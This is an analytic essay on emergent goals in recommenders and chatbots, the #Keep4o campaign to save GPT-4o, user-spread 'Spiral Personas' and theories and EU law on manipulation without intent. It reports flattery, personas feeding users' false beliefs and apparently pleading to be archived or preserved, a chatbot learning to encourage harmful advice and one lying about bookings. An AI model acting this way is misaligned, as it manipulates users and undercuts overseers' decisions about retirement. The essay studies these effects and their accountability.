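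A system that includes people can pursue a goal that none of them has. Cristianini and colleagues give the example of eBay, where every bidder wants to pay as little as possible and the auction finds the one who will pay the most. On their definition, a system has a goal if it chooses its own actions and does better than chance at bringing about some outcome. Nobody at YouTube picks each recommendation and no viewer controls the overall result, but the recommendations keep raising clicks and watch time. Cristianini and colleagues conclude that the machine as a whole has the goal of engagement. Viewers and designers may have different goals, and the designers perhaps hoped to offer people something worthwhile.

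This definition is close to the one from 1943 and is easy to meet, since a thermostat chooses its actions in the same sense. Cristianini and colleagues also rely on Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does, which doesn't distinguish goals from side effects. A recommender may attract clicks and spread false stories, for example, but only the clicks look like a goal. If false stories stopped attracting clicks, training would replace them with something else, whereas if clicks fell, training would change the recommender to raise them again.

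One could reply that the goal belongs to the company, because its employees chose the score. Cristianini and colleagues anticipate this and argue that a goal that comes from outside doesn't make a system less autonomous. All eels tend to migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each eel chooses its own actions on the way. That is a fair point about how the system acts, but it doesn't settle whose goal it is. No one decided where eels should go, while people at YouTube decided what to measure and could change it.

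The company behind the invented recommender wanted clicks and chose to count them over ten days, so getting clicks is the company's goal, though it may also be the system's. But nobody at the company decided to narrow people's tastes. Training produced the narrow recommendations because the shift in taste raised the ten-day total, and if the company went back to daily scoring, training would no longer favor causing that shift. The shift is therefore an effective goal of the trained system, as a means to clicks, even if nobody intended it. If the company finds out and keeps the ten-day score anyway, its claim that it didn't intend the shift becomes much weaker. Carroll, Chan and colleagues insist that designers are responsible for making such systems safe even when the systems behave unpredictably. Whether the influence also counts as manipulation is a separate question.

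Treating users and software as one system helps explain the narrow diet, because half of the process takes place in the users. But calling that system a machine with goals of its own can lead people to overlook the company, much as talk of what a robotaxi needs can lead them to overlook Waymo. Cristianini and colleagues write that these systems have no driver, and cite the trouble social networks have in stopping certain content from spreading. Meta's experiments show that a company can change the rules of its feed when it wants to. They also show that people's attitudes may not change as a result, so the company may still have little control over the outcome.

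## Chatbot personas that users spread and defend

In August 2025, OpenAI removed the language model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after thousands of users set out to save it. These users acted deliberately, whereas viewers who change a recommender through their clicks usually don't mean to. GPT-4o had a known fault, a tendency to flatter people, and some users spoke of it as a friend. It may be the closest real case to a machine that gained protectors through a fault, but that depends on whether people defended it because of the flattery.

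### Removal, return and retirement

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, pieced together the main dates from OpenAI's announcements and release notes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o. |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering or agreeable. |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI removes GPT-4o. It restores GPT-4o after protests. |
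| 27 September 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that the system may switch models when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user chose. |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT. |

According to Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, GPT-4o returned within days as a legacy option, but GPT-5 remained the default. Wu reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing uses to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. But in August 2025 OpenAI had also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so it apparently regarded part of users' attachment to GPT-4o as a defect.

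GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six months after its return, and without the protests it presumably wouldn't have. This is fairly direct evidence for the part of claim (b) about persistence. It doesn't show that being defended shaped the model's behavior, because GPT-4o already behaved that way before users defended it. There is also little sign that OpenAI intended users to defend the model. It presumably wanted people to like its product, but the campaign opposed its plans, and a member of its technical staff publicly expressed hope that the model would die soon. The protection had limits, since OpenAI retired the model in February 2026 even though posting peaked around then.

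OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update more than three months before the campaign began, so the campaigners weren't defending that version. They may have been defending a milder form of the same flattery, but it's impossible to tell from the dates alone.

### What the campaigners said

The campaign used the hashtag #Keep4o on the social network X. Lai collected 1,482 English posts that used it between 6 and 14 August 2025, and two researchers coded every post for ten themes. By her count, 402 posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 192 expressed practical dependence on it, with 93 posts in both groups. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

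The totals are hard to interpret. Lai's appendix lists a code for treating the model as more than a tool under attachment, but the coders gave that code to 489 posts, so the attachment total of 402 must leave some of them out. Only 55 posts received the code for productivity, so most of the 192 posts counted as practical dependence must have come from a different code, for feeling respected and understood. Purely practical dependence was probably rarer in these posts than that total suggests. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so a few very active people had a large influence on all the counts.

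Many users were angry at losing a choice. Lai found that 28% of posts with language about lost choice also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced", about half mentioned rights. Language about lost choice had no clear connection with expressions of grief. The percentages are rough, because a program found these posts by searching for set phrases and missed most of those that human coders had marked as being about lost choice. But they suggest that some of the anger was the kind people might feel if a company took away any product they had paid for.

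Wu studied a much larger sample of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, did the coding. It found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 posts, and could assign up to two kinds of reason to each:

- trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship (37%);
- the model's style and the quality of its replies (31%);
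- users' rights and fair treatment (29%);
- the lack of an equivalent alternative (28%);
- wider social and ethical concerns (25%);
- personalised help and a history of working together (11%).

Wu has tested the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, using five models and one human coder, whose codes agreed moderately well. She has not yet reported such tests for the posts' themes or demands.

If people defended GPT-4o because it seemed to suffer, some of them would probably say so. Wu's category for demands about rights and welfare contains 3,371 posts, or 12% of those that made a specific demand. This overstates concern for the model, because the category combines the moral status of AI with the rights of its users. Far more posts demanded that OpenAI explain and answer for its decisions (46%) or keep the model available (42%). Some people may still have been moved by a plea from the model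 without mentioning it.

Both samples consist of people who chose to post under a campaign's hashtag, so they exclude users who preferred GPT-5 and users who missed GPT-4o but didn't post about it. Neither researcher examined the posters' conversations with GPT-4o, so the studies can't show whether it ever encouraged anyone to campaign for it or whether users came up with the idea themselves.

The campaigners could also have been mistaken about what they had lost. Many said the newer models lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies. Average empathy was 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o was clearly worse at detecting danger. In one script, in which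 a minor disclosed self-harm, its detection score was 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was better at avoiding advice best left to professionals.

This doesn't prove that the campaigners imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman instructed all three models to be warm, which may have hidden a difference in their default warmth. They also tested the smallest GPT-5 model, not the one that had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and nobody who missed GPT-4o rated the replies. Missing a crisis is a serious fault, but there is no evidence that it led anyone to defend GPT-4o, and many of the model's defenders may never have seen it happen.

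### Lopez's cases

Some users tried to spread the characters they had met in their chats. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes searching by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. A comment below the post, evidently hers, mentions 115 recorded cases, and another comment estimates the total at between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

A typical case began around April 2025, when a user reported that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a persona with its own name and character. The user introduced the persona on Reddit, and over the following weeks the chatbot wrote more and more of the account's posts. The user and chatbot then often started a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Some users shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Others saved a description of their persona to re-create it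 later, if necessary on another company's model. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas because spirals recur in their writing. The vast majority of the cases she found began with GPT-4o, though most large models could sustain an existing persona.

Lopez compares the relationship to symbiosis, and calls it parasitism when it harms the user. She stresses that parasites usually don't intend harm, but follow instincts that happen to depend on a creature that gets hurt. In her view, flattery becomes parasitism when feeding a user's false beliefs also helps such personas multiply. She thinks this happens in most cases, although she found many that seemed harmless and some in which the user may have benefited. She thinks the parasitism is most likely unplanned, but doesn't rule out that some personas act deliberately.

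Her search was good for finding a pattern, but it can't show how common the pattern is, because she looked for accounts that fitted it and had no random sample to compare them with. She found few transcripts and didn't interview the users, so her judgements about who was harmed, and about whether the chatbot or the user led, rest mostly on public posts.

An early commenter objected that Lopez had left out what the users believed. If they thought a conscious being was in trouble, they would naturally post on its behalf, which the commenter called misguided altruism. The commenter compared describing their behaviour without their beliefs to describing Christians as carriers of an unusual text that makes them build large halls. Lopez replied that an ant infected by a parasitic fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. Both could be right, because users' beliefs can explain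 each act of copying while the copying explains why certain personas are common, as with the repairs to the rattling printer.

### Sincere personas and successful texts

*Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay that builds on Lopez's post, argues that what reproduces is a pattern of information, such as a prompt or a saved description, rather than the persona itself. On this view, the persona is more like a symptom that appears wherever the pattern takes hold. Selection would then act on the pattern, so a persona could sincerely ask only for peaceful coexistence, in whatever sense a persona can be sincere, and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. Judging the persona's honesty would therefore reveal little about the pattern.

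The author applies this to suffering, suggesting that a pattern may benefit from creating personas that appear to suffer, or even do suffer. The essay doesn't specify the benefit, but protection is an obvious possibility. Many of the personas in Lopez's cases wrote of an "ache", which she interprets as being about their lack of continuity after a chat ends. A user who reads this may save the persona's description or move the persona to another model. Lopez herself began archiving persona descriptions as a gesture of goodwill after she decoded an exchange in which two chatbots endorsed non-violence and the preservation of life.

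If patterns that produced pleas to be saved lasted longer because of those pleas, being saved would be an effective goal of the patterns, even if the text contained no plan to be saved. One person's archive shows only that someone can save a persona that pleads. Selection would also require that people save or copy pleading personas more often than others, and that the copies plead too.

*Persona Parasitology* also makes predictions based on how biological parasites spread. A pattern that lives in a long private relationship needs a user who is well enough to keep coming back, so selection should make it milder. One that spreads through Reddit needs the user to function only long enough to post. One that gets into the training text of future models can do still more harm, since it needs nothing from the user after the upload. The author expected distinct variants to develop for these routes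 within about a year. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, although with few users the personas might not have gone through enough rounds of copying. It is now late 2026, and checking the prediction properly would require coding recent cases in the same way as the older ones.

### Selection, training or ordinary liking?

An obvious objection to the comparison with parasites is that language models have no history of inherited variation like the one behind chicks' begging calls. Engineers adjust a model in training and then run exact copies of it, and a copy that gains a devoted user doesn't leave more descendants than one that gains none.

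This is a good objection to treating the model as the parasite. It is weaker against the idea that texts are being selected, because people copy prompts and descriptions, change them, and pass some on more than others. But selection also depends on how much of the persona the copied text carries. One commenter on Lopez's post compared the process to prion disease, in which a misfolded protein makes others misfold. The misfolded protein passes on very little information, because the others could already fold that way. If a prompt only sets off a behavior GPT-4o was already prone to, copying the prompt copies almost nothing of the persona, and selection has little to act on.

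Training for approval could have produced the traits without any copying between users. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* notes that vaguely spiritual writing is common in the text models learn from, and that some people respond to it with extreme enthusiasm. A model trained to get good ratings might learn to produce it for those people, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to encourage the few users who rewarded harmful advice. This would explain why most of the cases started with one model. It also fits the timing, since GPT-4o had been available for almost a year before the wave of April 2025, and Lopez mainly suspects an update from late March. She doubts that the flattering update caused the wave, because she dates that update to the end of April.

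Training on ratings is also a kind of selection, but it favours whatever pleases the user in the chat. If a chatbot's pleas to be saved annoyed most users, training would tend to remove them, even if they would have persuaded a few users to start a campaign.

The personas' shared vocabulary doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), an anonymous blog post, points out that chatbots learn from largely the same text, so their shared mentions of an ache aren't independent evidence. Models trained later may also have learned the word from users' posts. The blogger proposes training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes those posts, then asking both neutral questions about the gap between chats.

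Many of GPT-4o's defenders may have protested simply because they liked the product, had built habits around it and lost it overnight. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT along with GPT-4o. If people mainly objected to losing a familiar tool, the number of protests per regular user should be roughly similar for all four models. If it was much higher for GPT-4o, attachment to its personas might be the reason, though people might also just have preferred its writing.

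Reports of Spiral Personas seem to have become rarer, but the only counts are informal. After GPT-4o's retirement, the moderator of a Reddit forum that receives such posts had the impression that they had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. Someone who had tracked cases from the start, apparently Lopez, rechecked them in December 2025 and found only about half still active. A decline favours explanations based on the model over the idea that a persona is a text that can run on any model. But GPT-4o was still available in December, so its retirement can't have caused that part of the decline. Some users may have lost interest, and switching emotional conversations to other models may have interrupted their personas.

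Better data could separate the explanations, since they lead to different predictions.

| What to measure | If people's copying selects the texts | If training for approval made the traits | If people just liked the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a persona re-created from saved text resemble the original more than it resembles other personas on the same model? | Yes | Not much, because the model supplies most of the character | No prediction |
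| Do expressions of distress become more common in later copies? | Yes, if distress gets personas saved | Not unless the model changes | No |
| What happens if engineers retrain the model without users' ratings? | Copied texts still produce the personas | The personas mostly disappear | People defend the model if it remains as useful and pleasant |
| What happens after a model's retirement? | New cases continue on other models | New cases fall until another model learns similar habits | Protests fade as people find replacements |

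Researchers could start on the first two measurements with public posts and saved descriptions, if they compared pleading personas with others from the same months and model. Only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o. Outsiders can't even rerun the version that started most of Lopez's cases because, as Wu notes, the latest fixed version OpenAI offers to software developers dates from November 2024. OpenAI may also have the records that would show whether GPT-4o asked people to save it before they offered to.

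## Manipulation and responsibility without intent

An app can steer people in ways nobody planned, and then a complaint that it is manipulating them can't be explained as a complaint about its makers. A recommender can learn to shift people's tastes because the shift raises its score, and a chatbot trained on approval can learn to encourage whichever users will reward it. *Manipulation* is influence that is wrong or defective in a way that honest persuasion is not, and philosophers disagree about whether it requires an intention. Their answers affect whether such steering counts as manipulation, but don't settle who is responsible for it.

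### Wanting someone to go wrong

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by leading him into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. These ideals are the manipulator's own. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, compares this with deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes is true. Someone who passes on a false rumour they believe isn't deceiving anyone and, on Noggle's view, isn't manipulating anyone either.

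The main reason for requiring an intention is to exclude accidents. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), the philosopher Jessica Pepp and three co-authors imagine Daniel, who has been sober for three months. At dinner he sees someone who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without giving him a reason to want it, but hasn't manipulated him. Noggle's view correctly excludes this case because the stranger wasn't trying to do anything to Daniel.

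But the requirement may be too strict even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marcia Baron, who argues that to be manipulative, it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty and seem manipulative, although Joan doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt. Small children also seem to manipulate their parents before they can form an intention as complicated as the one Noggle describes.

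Klenk adds the case of a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where students are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat salad, and would presumably be just as pleased if they chose it after careful thought. If this is manipulation, the students' poor reasoning is a side effect and not the aim. The same is true of a company that wants clicks and doesn't care why people click. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) puts more weight on how the influence works, treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

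### Influence that is there because it works

In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues consider three responses to the problem machines pose for theories of manipulation. The first is to keep the existing theories with slight changes. The second is to decide that it doesn't matter whether machines literally manipulate people, as long as describing them that way helps us make sense of our dealings with them. The third, which they tentatively favour, is to revise the concept of manipulation to fit machines better.

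Under their revised concept, a feature or behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency helps to explain why it is there. They illustrate this with an invented Instagram algorithm, which an engineer trains to show people videos and advertisements that will interest them, measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up pairing far-right videos that call for insurrection with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others find them frightening, but both groups keep watching. The engineer didn't expect this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. In the earlier example, no effect on Daniel explains why the stranger at dinner looks the way they do.

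The second condition is close to claim (b), that the effect on people explains why a system behaves as it does or persists. Retraining a recommender on a different score could therefore help to show whether its influence is manipulative, but it would not be enough, because manipulative influence must also bypass people's judgement.

Klenk's own theory, the *indifference view*, defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal by a method that was not chosen to reveal reasons to the person (*Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk 2024). In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he borrows an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a passenger warns a driver about an obstacle. The passenger influences the driver but does nothing wrong. The warning shows the driver a reason to brake, and the passenger gives it for that purpose.

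For Klenk, the influence still can't be an accident, but it only needs a function, not the intention that Noggle requires. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whether or not any designer intended this. YouTube's recommender has the function of keeping people watching, and its choice of the next video doesn't depend on whether the video gives them a reason to watch it.

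In Klenk's view, people can also manipulate others with sound arguments. He imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters have reasoned well, but Klenk thinks she has manipulated them, because she would have used any other method that worked better.

### A road sign, a ranking algorithm and a sad robot

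Three cases help show where the views differ. In the first, the wind turns a road sign so that it points the wrong way. In the second, a ranking algorithm trained to keep people on a site learns to promote posts that make them angry, and nobody at the company knows. In the third, a designer makes a delivery robot show a sad face when it gets stuck, because tests have shown that people give more help to robots that look sad.

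| Case | Noggle (1996) | Pepp and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turned sign | No. Nobody is trying to mislead drivers. | No. The wind would have turned it however drivers reacted. | No. Pointing that way has no function. |
| The ranking algorithm | No, unless someone wants viewers to be angrier than they should be. | Yes, if the anger bypasses viewers' judgement. | Yes. It chooses posts to hold attention, not to reveal reasons. |
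| The sad robot | Yes, if the designer thinks that pity for a robot is out of place. | Yes, if the pity bypasses people's judgement. | Yes, if the designer chose the face only because it works. |

All three views exclude the sign, so a view can exclude accidents without requiring an intention. They differ most on the ranking algorithm, where the effect explains the behaviour even though nobody intended the effect.

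The robot is a harder case than it looks because it really does need a push, so the face is partly honest. A designer might see it as a kind of warning light. A spoken message explaining what is wrong and what to do would be easier to defend on any of these views. In Klenk's terms, the message gives people a reason to help, while the sad face may only make them uncomfortable until they do.

The two newer views differ if we change the second case so that the algorithm promotes an excellent lecture because people watch it to the end. Pepp and colleagues would have no reason to call this manipulation, since the lecture doesn't bypass anybody's judgement. For Klenk it still seems to be manipulation, because the algorithm chose the lecture the same way it chose the angry posts.

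### Do the newer views count too much?

The lecture suggests that Klenk's definition is too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview also chooses a method because it works, even though a good suit is hardly a reason to hire them, but few people would call this manipulation. The smoke alarm patent raises a similar problem, because the chirp gives people a reason to act but its random timing only makes delay unpleasant. Klenk acknowledges that it remains "a key challenge" to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative.

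Klenk suggests comparing the method used with the one an influencer trying to reveal reasons would have chosen. By this test, the algorithm that recommends the lecture might not count as manipulative, because a system that tried to give people reasons might have recommended it too. But the insincere politician wouldn't count as manipulative either, since an honest one could have given the same arguments. Klenk would have to give up one of his own examples or find a different test.

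A variation on the road sign example poses a problem for Pepp and colleagues' view. Suppose the council repairs only the signs that drivers report. If a turned sign sends drivers into a field, someone reports it the same day, but one that sends them on a plausible detour may stay up for years because nobody notices the mistake. The sign then stays up partly because it misleads drivers without their noticing, but it would be odd to say that it manipulates them.

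One reply is that the drivers reason well from false information, so nothing bypasses their judgement. On that view the sign doesn't manipulate drivers, but the chatbot that learned to lie about bookings might not manipulate its users either, because they also reasoned well from false information. It seems better to count a system as manipulative only if people's reactions shape what it does, and not just how long it stays in place. Through training, people's reactions shaped the chatbot's replies, whereas the sign would point the same way however drivers reacted.

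Another response is to accept a broad definition and stop assuming that manipulation is bad. Shlomo Cohen (2025) counts many harmless ways of easing social awkwardness as manipulation and argues that it isn't typically bad. But then calling an algorithm manipulative would no longer be much of a criticism, and people would need some other way to identify the harmful cases. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates some other right. Klenk took a related approach in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), arguing that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way.

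The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, finding the feature of an influence that people object to matters more than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. This is sensible advice for designers, who can check whether a chatbot gives false information about bookings, or whether a ranking algorithm promotes posts that its users later regret reading, without settling what manipulation is.

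### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In their survey, Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which definitions of manipulation by AI systems differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

The first question is whether the system's training gives it an incentive to change people. Researchers can look for one by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path runs from the system's choices through the user's state of mind to the score the system is trained to maximise, the system has an incentive to influence that state. But a system can behave manipulatively without such an incentive. A language model may pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating examples in novels and internet posts, so an investigator has to examine the training data as well as the score.

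Carroll and colleagues define *intent* by behaviour. In their sense, a system intends an action if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the action will affect some objective. This formal stand-in for intention separates systems that reliably act on an incentive from systems that merely have one. They say explicitly that it is not a claim about the system's mind or moral status. A practical sign of intent, which resembles the Kenton test, would be that a system changes its tactics to keep its influence over someone when the old tactics stop working.

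The intent axis separates systematic behavior from chance. While a ranking algorithm is learning, it tries posts at random, and at some point it will show somebody an enraging one for the first time. The post may harm the reader, who doesn't know why it appeared, and the algorithm had an incentive to show it. This meets the other three conditions, even though the algorithm showed the post by chance. After a million rounds in which angry posts held people's attention, it shows them systematically. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a definition without intent risks counting the first post too. But they also say that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, or how much of it would be enough, so a definition that includes it is hard to apply.

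*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence that people know about persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. The encyclopedia gives good counterexamples. Nagging and guilt trips are obvious, and people commonly call them manipulative, but they aren't coercive. Much the same could be said of a robot with a sad face. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system changed them may prompt them to answer yes.

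*Harm* requires a comparison with how people would have fared otherwise. For a recommender, the alternative could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform at all, and whether the recommender counts as harmful can depend on which is chosen. Not all influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which is supposed to change what students believe.

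### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act (2024) includes a ban on some kinds of manipulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the aim is to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions. For a practice to fall under Article 5(1)(a), all of these conditions must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
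- The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

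The words "or the effect" mean that the prohibition can apply even if nobody wanted to distort people's behaviour. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that nobody has to have intended significant harm either, provided that the harm results from the manipulative practice. The recital also says that a regulator may be unable to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that its provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

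Unless a technique is subliminal, the ban requires it to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, so it is less clear how the ban applies to techniques that nobody chose. A company could argue that its ranking algorithm learned to provoke anger by itself, if the purpose has to belong to a person. That argument is much weaker if a purpose can also be what a system is optimised for, as in Klenk's view.

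The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) offer some support for the second reading. The Commission gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that may itself use manipulative and deceptive techniques, and expects the provider to prevent such "prohibited behaviour of the AI system" before putting the chatbot on the market. The example doesn't require anyone to have planned the techniques. But the guidelines aren't binding, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) describes them as a first interpretation that the Commission may update.

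The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities must assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover (Pingen, 2025).

### What remains to be proved

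Other areas of law already differ on whether they require intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent either, but the legal scholar Lauren Willis found that courts still treat proof of intent as key evidence. Removing the intent requirement from a law may therefore affect court decisions less than the new wording suggests.

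Even where intent doesn't matter, an authority applying the European ban would have to prove the technique, the impaired decision, the harm and the connection between them. How hard this is depends on the system. Suppose a chatbot on the market encouraged a person in distress to take drugs by assuring them it was safe. The authority could use the conversation to prove what the chatbot said, and the harm could be serious, but it would be harder to prove that the person wouldn't have taken the drugs anyway. Deception would be easier to prove in the case of the chatbot that lied about bookings, but a missed flight probably isn't significant harm.

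The ranking algorithm would be harder still. No single post has to be false or do much harm, and the effect may appear only after months. An authority would need to know what users would have done with a different feed. When researchers changed real feeds, political attitudes moved slightly or not at all, so an authority can't assume a large effect on decisions. Willis points out that a company may personalise its advertising into so many versions that it can't monitor them all or recover them later. An authority might then be unable to find out what a particular person saw.

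### Foreseeing an effect and leaving it in place

People are often responsible for effects they didn't intend. Suppose Bob burns down his garage, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. By Ward and colleagues' definition, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, but few people would think this excuses him.

A company whose algorithm learns to feed outrage may pass through several stages. At first it may have been unable to foresee the effect. If it could have foreseen the effect but never checked, it was negligent. Once it finds out and leaves the algorithm running, it is in much the same position as Bob. And if it keeps the algorithm *because* angry people stay longer, it now intends the anger as a means of holding their attention, and even Noggle might call that manipulation. The algorithm can behave the same way throughout, while the company's knowledge and its reason for doing nothing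 change.

Under the Commission's guidelines, providers have a duty from the second stage on. They must not market systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and they should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harms, such as safer design, restrictions on use and more control for users. Pepp and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They call the algorithm itself the manipulator, but they give companies the duty to take precautions before releasing it.

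What a company can be expected to foresee depends on what people have learned. Years of published experiments have shown that systems trained on clicks or approval can learn to exploit their users, so a company can no longer easily claim that it didn't foresee this. Carroll and colleagues also note that platforms have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait in their feeds. A company that has done this has presumably noticed what its system tends to promote.

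If fault depended only on what a company knew, a company could protect itself by not looking for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues warn that a public demonstration of manipulation would probably hurt the company responsible, which gives it a reason to avoid investigating and to keep outsiders from investigating. A standard based on what a company should have foreseen makes ignorance less useful as a defense. The ban also lets developers investigate, because it doesn't cover research and testing before a system reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions, so a company can study manipulation more freely with simulated users than with the public.

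Fault doesn't depend on manipulation, either. If drivers tell the council that its sign points the wrong way and it does nothing, the council is at fault for every later wrong turn, although nobody has manipulated the drivers. Similarly, the pressure that Waymo's stranded cars put on people nearby isn't manipulation on any of the three views, because people's reactions aren't why the cars block the road. But Waymo knows about the problem, and how much it is to blame depends on how often this happens, what it would have cost to prevent, and how long the company has known.
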